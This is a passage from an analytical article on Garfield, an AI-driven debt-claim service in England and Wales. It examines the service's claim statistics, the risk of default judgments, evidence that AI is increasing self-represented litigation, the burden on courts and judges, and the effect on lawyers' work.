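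| | Garfield, to August 2026 | County courts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | about 700 | 1,938,000 |
| Defended claims | about 7 | 279,000 |
| Defended claims as a share of all claims | 1% | 14% |
| Trials | 1 | 54,000 |
| Trials as a share of defended claims | 14% | 19% |

The two columns count different things, so Garfield's low 1% defence rate is not directly comparable with the national rate. Garfield's total includes every debt a user starts on the platform, perhaps with a £2 reminder, while the courts' total includes only issued claims. If 50 of the 700 debts had reached court, the seven defences would match the national rate. One trial from about seven defended claims is also unremarkable.

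The platform is still tiny. The county courts received about 1.6 million money claims in 2025. Garfield's users started roughly 490 a year, even counting those that ended with a letter, or about one for every 3,200 the courts received. Judgments on the official register average about £2,400, so the 1.2 million judgments of 2025 were worth very roughly £2.9bn. Garfield's £500,000 is less than 0.02% of that.

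The firm does not appear to have published a success rate, so outsiders can't tell how many of its users got any money. There is also no comparison group. Many late invoices get paid eventually, and if 80% of the £500,000 would have arrived after one more phone call, Garfield's contribution was about £100,000. For access to justice, the most useful figure would be the share of debts that creditors would otherwise have written off. Garfield could ask users about this when they sign up, before they know how the claim turns out.

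Garfield could also measure the effect of its letters fairly cheaply. A business with several hundred overdue invoices could send Garfield's letter for half of them, chosen at random, and its usual reminder for the rest. Comparing payments after 60 days would show how much the letter adds, although it would not show how many freelancers would have given up.

### Who can use it

People like Tamires Camal Taquidir and Philip Young's brother-in-law Andy, who are owed a few debts and have nobody to chase them, most obviously benefit. But larger organisations can use the service too. The SRA described it as being for small and medium-sized businesses, "as well as law and other firms". CodeX TechIndex's *Garfield AI*, an entry in a Stanford University directory of legal technology, adds government and corporate legal departments to the target market. The entry may not be very reliable, because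 it lists subscriptions as the firm's source of income, while Young says the firm does not charge them.

Garfield's low prices give it a strong reason to look for bigger customers. If every one of its 700 claims had involved a £7.50 letter and a £50 claim form, the firm would have earned about £40,000 in 17 months. That would not cover one solicitor's £60,000 salary, and most clients stopped earlier and paid less. A finance department that uploads 200 overdue invoices brings in as many claims as Garfield has typically handled in five months. Wang Yanling, a law professor at South China Normal University, told China Newsweek that the business model can work because a few people can handle many cases.

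Such a company would save more money than a freelancer. Garfield would charge £1,500 for 200 letters before claim, while one of the cheaper solicitors would charge £10,000, at £50 each. A freelancer with one invoice would save £42.50. But the company probably already employs someone who could write the letters, so it would have chased most of the debts anyway. Without the saving and the guidance, the freelancer might not chase her debt at all.

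The service also doesn't favour small suppliers over large ones, so a wholesaler can use it against a struggling café as easily as a designer can.

Garfield can't help with most legal problems, including those of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating, a customer arguing about a faulty boiler or an employee who thinks her dismissal was unfair. China Newsweek cites a 2024 survey by the Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulators in England and Wales, in which 38% of people with a legal problem got no help, though presumably few of them were creditors with an unpaid invoice.

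Someone without internet access, or without the confidence to use an online service, would need another person to operate it for them. Briggs recalled that his 2016 plan for an online court depended on digital help for litigants who struggled with computers. A builder who agrees jobs in conversation, takes cash and keeps few records has little to upload, even if his claim is as valid as Taquidir's.

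### People who never answer the claim

Garfield acts for creditors, so when a claim succeeds, a debtor has to pay. Most defendants who lose in the county court never take part in the case. Of the 1.2 million judgments in 2025, 1,118,000 were default judgments. Credit Connect's *County Court judgment volumes hit highest levels since 2019* reports that about 1.02 million judgments that year were against consumers and 176,273 against businesses, and that 43% of all judgments were for less than £500.

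A default judgment doesn't prove that the defendant owed the money. Many defendants probably do owe it and have no defence. Others have moved and never receive the papers, are too anxious to open them, or have a good defence but don't know how to write it down. The official statistics don't separate these groups, so nobody can work out from them how many default judgments are wrong.

Such errors are more likely to matter when claims are cheap to bring. A creditor who has prepared one standard claim can prepare the next for almost nothing, but each defendant has to read and answer their own. A creditor who sues 1,000 people over a charge that 50 of them don't owe may win nearly all 1,000 claims if hardly anybody replies. The court would normally discover the 50 mistakes only if those defendants responded or later applied to set the judgments aside.

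Private parking companies probably caused the record number of claims in April to June 2026, which shows how many claims this kind of creditor can produce. According to Legal Futures, the courts received about 57,000 more claims than in the same quarter of 2025, and claims under £500 rose by 21%. Those extra small claims, around 42,000 of them, made up about three-quarters of the total increase. Judgments rose by 26%.

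Parking companies could already do this with ordinary software, because their claims differ mainly in the driver's name, the date and the registration number. AI cuts costs most for claims that a person once had to draft individually, such as a dispute over what a consultant agreed to do. Creditors with such claims usually sue one customer at a time, and those customers are more likely than the drivers to know what the claim is about.

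The two kinds of claim could become more alike. In *Justice in the machine age*, Hogan Lovells predicts that claimant law firms and claims management companies will use AI to standardise their work further and bring more claims. The law firm says the remaining deterrents are issue fees and the risk of paying the other side's costs. On the small claims track, rule 27.14 removes most of the costs risk, and the issue fee for a claim of up to £300 is only £35. Hogan Lovells also expects more threatening letters that never lead to a claim, since sending one usually carries no risk.

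Defendants have some protection. Individuals have 30 days to answer a letter before claim, and a solicitor is accountable for the documents in a Garfield claim. But someone who uses a general chatbot to sue a neighbour may have nobody checking the claim.

Having a default judgment set aside is a much weaker remedy for small debts, because applying costs £321, more than the whole debt in many parking cases. A defendant who never received a claim for £250 may find it cheaper to pay than to show that he didn't owe it, unless his income is low enough for help with the fee. If he doesn't find out about the judgment within a month, he also loses the chance to clear it from his credit record by paying.

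Defendants who do respond are also less likely than claimants to have a lawyer. In claims defended between October and December 2025, 80% of claimants had legal representation, compared with 42% of defendants. Only the claimant was represented in 41% of these claims, and only the defendant in 3%.

AI could narrow that gap, because a chatbot can draft a defence as easily as a claim. Legal Futures' *Vos eyes machine-made decisions for property disputes* reports that Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice in England and Wales), told housing lawyers that AI could be "particularly helpful" to unrepresented tenants defending eviction claims, who often struggle to explain their position coherently. He also thought AI would be good at sorting out complicated rent accounts. Both would also help someone defending a debt claim, who may need to show which payments they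 made and when.

So far, the court figures show no sign that defendants are responding more often. They defended 15.0% of claims in 2024 and 14.4% in 2025. The Law Gazette reported a 15% rise in the number of defended claims in April to June 2026, but the total number of claims rose almost as fast, so the share was again about 14.4%. A change in the mix of claims could hide some effect of AI. But a chatbot can help only defendants who open their court papers and look for help, and the people most at risk from default judgments do neither.

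### How many more claims AI might bring

In a speech on 4 February 2026, Vos (2026), in *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, said that "almost every individual litigant in person and small business" was now using AI. They used to ask a lawyer first if they could find and afford one, he said, but now they ask ChatGPT or Copilot. A would-be litigant can then turn a mass of documents into an arguable claim. He predicted "many more civil claims because AI can create them free of charge", and said judges and courts needed to be ready. (Sir Colin Birss had succeeded him as Master of the Rolls by November 2026, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speeches* shows.)

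Vos cited no survey to support "almost every", which is probably an exaggeration. His argument doesn't depend on it, though, because small changes in behaviour could have a large effect on the courts. He estimated that about 15 million disputes arise in England and Wales each year. If AI led people to issue claims in one more dispute in every hundred, the county courts would receive 150,000 extra claims a year, an increase of about 8%.

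Briggs made a similar prediction in May 2026, when he warned of a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims. Briggs, who had tried asking AI for legal advice himself, said a chatbot can now turn a rambling account of a grievance into particulars of claim that are good enough to start a case, although a lawyer's draft might be better.

Neither judge offered evidence that the wave had arrived in England, and the county court figures don't yet show it either. Parking claims can explain most of the recent growth. The Ministry's bulletin gives the share of claimants without a lawyer only for defended claims, where it was about 20% in October to December 2025. That share should start to rise if free chatbots are creating many new litigants.

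The American federal courts have much better data. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. People without lawyers accounted for around 11% of cases for about two decades, but 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. *The New Pro Se*, which covers about 2.8 million filings, finds a nearly identical rise among plaintiffs, from 11.3% before generative AI became widespread to 16.9% afterwards. Both shares rose by about half, less than the rough doubling mentioned in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

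The number of lawsuits rose more steeply than the share. According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), people without lawyers filed an average of about 23,000 federal suits a year between 2005 and 2022, then 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. The figure for 2026 was 29,323 as of May. If that count starts in January, the full-year total would be about 70,000. If it starts in October, with the US government's financial year, the total would be about 44,000 and growth would have slowed sharply. The second reading seems more likely, because Shah and Levy report their main results by financial year.

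To test whether AI was involved, Shah and Levy ran a detector for AI-written text on a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints filed before AI tools became available, so false alarms can't explain the rise. The detector would miss complaints that people wrote themselves after getting advice from a chatbot.

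This is good evidence that people are using AI to sue, but weaker evidence that they would not have sued without it. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so Shah and Levy had no comparison group without AI. They rely instead on how stable the share had been for twenty years and on differences in growth between types of case, which are hard to explain without AI. Self-representation rose in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, which mainly require telling a clear story in a standard format. It hardly changed in patent and securities cases, which need specialist knowledge throughout.

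An unpaid invoice is much more like a consumer credit dispute than a patent case, which suggests a similar rise in England. Shah and Levy think the effect is probably larger in American state courts, which have lower fees and simpler rules than federal ones, but California's small claims filings have not risen. English small claims need more drafting than Californian ones but much less than federal lawsuits, so a modest rise in claims from individuals seems most likely, mainly in disputes that are hard to fit on a form.

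### What judges would have to absorb

A chatbot may draft a claim in seconds, but court staff and judges need far longer to read it and respond. Briggs doubts that taxpayers will fund many more staff and judges. Ten years ago the civil courts made an annual surplus of about £100 million, which could have paid for extra judges, but the surplus disappeared in the pandemic and has not returned. The criminal courts' backlog also has a stronger claim to any new money. Briggs does not think the courts should use higher fees to hold claims back either. He cites the 2017 *UNISON* case, in which the Supreme Court struck down employment tribunal fees because they kept people from bringing claims.

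Most of the strain would fall on trials, a small part of the system. Default judgments need no hearing, so 100,000 more undefended claims would take up very little of judges' time. The county courts held 9,600 small claims trials in October to December 2025, a rate of about 38,000 a year. Suppose AI increased that by 10%, and a judge can hear cases for 1,000 hours a year. The extra trials would occupy about four full-time judges if they took an hour each, or about eleven if they took three hours each, like Taquidir's. These figures exclude the time to read the papers and write judgments.

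Better court papers could save some of that time. *Justice Carr Says AI Helps Judges Digest Lawyerless Filings* (Austin, 2026) reports that the Lady Chief Justice, Sue Carr, told lawmakers that some judges find AI makes submissions from litigants in person easier to follow. If the number of hearings rose by 10%, judges could keep up by shortening each one by about 9%, or less than six minutes of a one-hour hearing. A clear chronology and a numbered bundle could plausibly save that much. If the number of hearings doubled, each would have to take half as long, which better papers are unlikely to achieve.

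AI can also make the papers longer. At a minute a page, Taquidir's 150 pages of evidence would take two and a half hours to read, almost as long as her trial. By mid-2025, self-represented cases in the American data produced 158% more docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded steps) in their first 180 days than before AI. The number of such cases rose by much less, which suggests each one generated more work. They also finished no faster. Foot Anstey expects unregulated AI tools to add to delays through inaccurate pleadings and defective applications.

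Mediators would see many of the extra disputes before a judge did. They settled 2,663 cases in July 2026, not far below the monthly average of about 3,200 small claims trials. The court service's recent figures show a success rate of about 38%, compared with 50% when mediation was voluntary. Legal Futures' *Access to justice is improving, says Master of the Rolls* reports a rate higher than 38%. Even at 38%, mediation is a cheap way to avoid a trial. A claimant with well-organised evidence might settle more easily, because the other side can see the case against it. But a chatbot that tells both sides they have a strong case could make them less willing to compromise.

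Both senior judges think the courts will need their own AI. Vos expects people to want machines to decide their minor disputes once they see how much faster and cheaper that would be, and notes that eBay claims to resolve 60 million disputes a year. He still wants humans to make the final decisions that affect people's lives, and doubts whether a machine can count as the "independent and impartial tribunal" that human rights law requires. Briggs thinks the public should decide. He guesses that most people would let a robot settle an argument over a second-hand kettle but would want a human judge if they could lose their home or go bankrupt.

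Taquidir's claim falls between those examples. The sum was small by the courts' standards, but the result depended on whether the judge believed a witness. A machine could more easily handle an invoice dispute in which both sides accept the documents and disagree only about the arithmetic.

New rules may take a long time. In 2016, Briggs recommended a committee to write rules for online courts. Parliament did not pass the necessary law until 2022, and by May 2026 the committee had not issued any final rules.

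### Whether the case created work for lawyers

Young told Legal Futures that the Wandsworth case disproves the idea that legal AI takes work from lawyers. He argued that without Garfield there would have been no case, and so no work for Taquidir's barrister, Dominic Li, or for the defendant's solicitors and barrister.

He is probably right about this one case. Li earned up to £1,000 that he would not otherwise have got from her. The defendant's lawyers may have earned much more, though their fees are not public. But it is strange to count the money the defendant had to spend on lawyers as a benefit of cheaper justice, particularly since he lost.

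The argument is much weaker for the platform as a whole, because only one of its roughly 700 claims reached trial. Suppose the trial produced £5,000 of legal work, including £4,000 for the defence. Lawyers would have lost the same amount if 100 of Garfield's users, one in seven, would otherwise have paid a solicitor £50 for a letter before claim. If the other six or so defended claims each brought defence lawyers another £1,000, the break-even number rises to 220 users, nearly a third. Nobody has published how many of Garfield's users would have hired a solicitor, so it could have either raised or lowered lawyers' income overall.

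Foot Anstey expects firms that depend on debt recovery and other high-volume work to face lower fees and fewer routine instructions. Barristers may gain if more small claims reach a hearing and claimants don't want to speak for themselves. Li told China Newsweek that AI could open up cases that used to be too small for lawyers, so the profession might even grow. He also worried that it would polarise, because lawyers already in demand could use AI to take on more work, while those who are struggling could find it even harder to get any.

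Junior lawyers have the most reason to worry. China Newsweek cites research by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard University, who found that generative AI disproportionately reduces demand for junior staff. Young, who remembers endless photocopying and document review from his early years at the law firm Baker McKenzie, thinks AI will free young lawyers to learn to think, communicate and earn clients' trust. That depends on firms still hiring them when there is less routine work to pay for their training. In Taquidir's case, the software did drafting that a conventional firm might have given to a trainee, and the junior lawyer who benefited was already a member of a leading commercial chambers.
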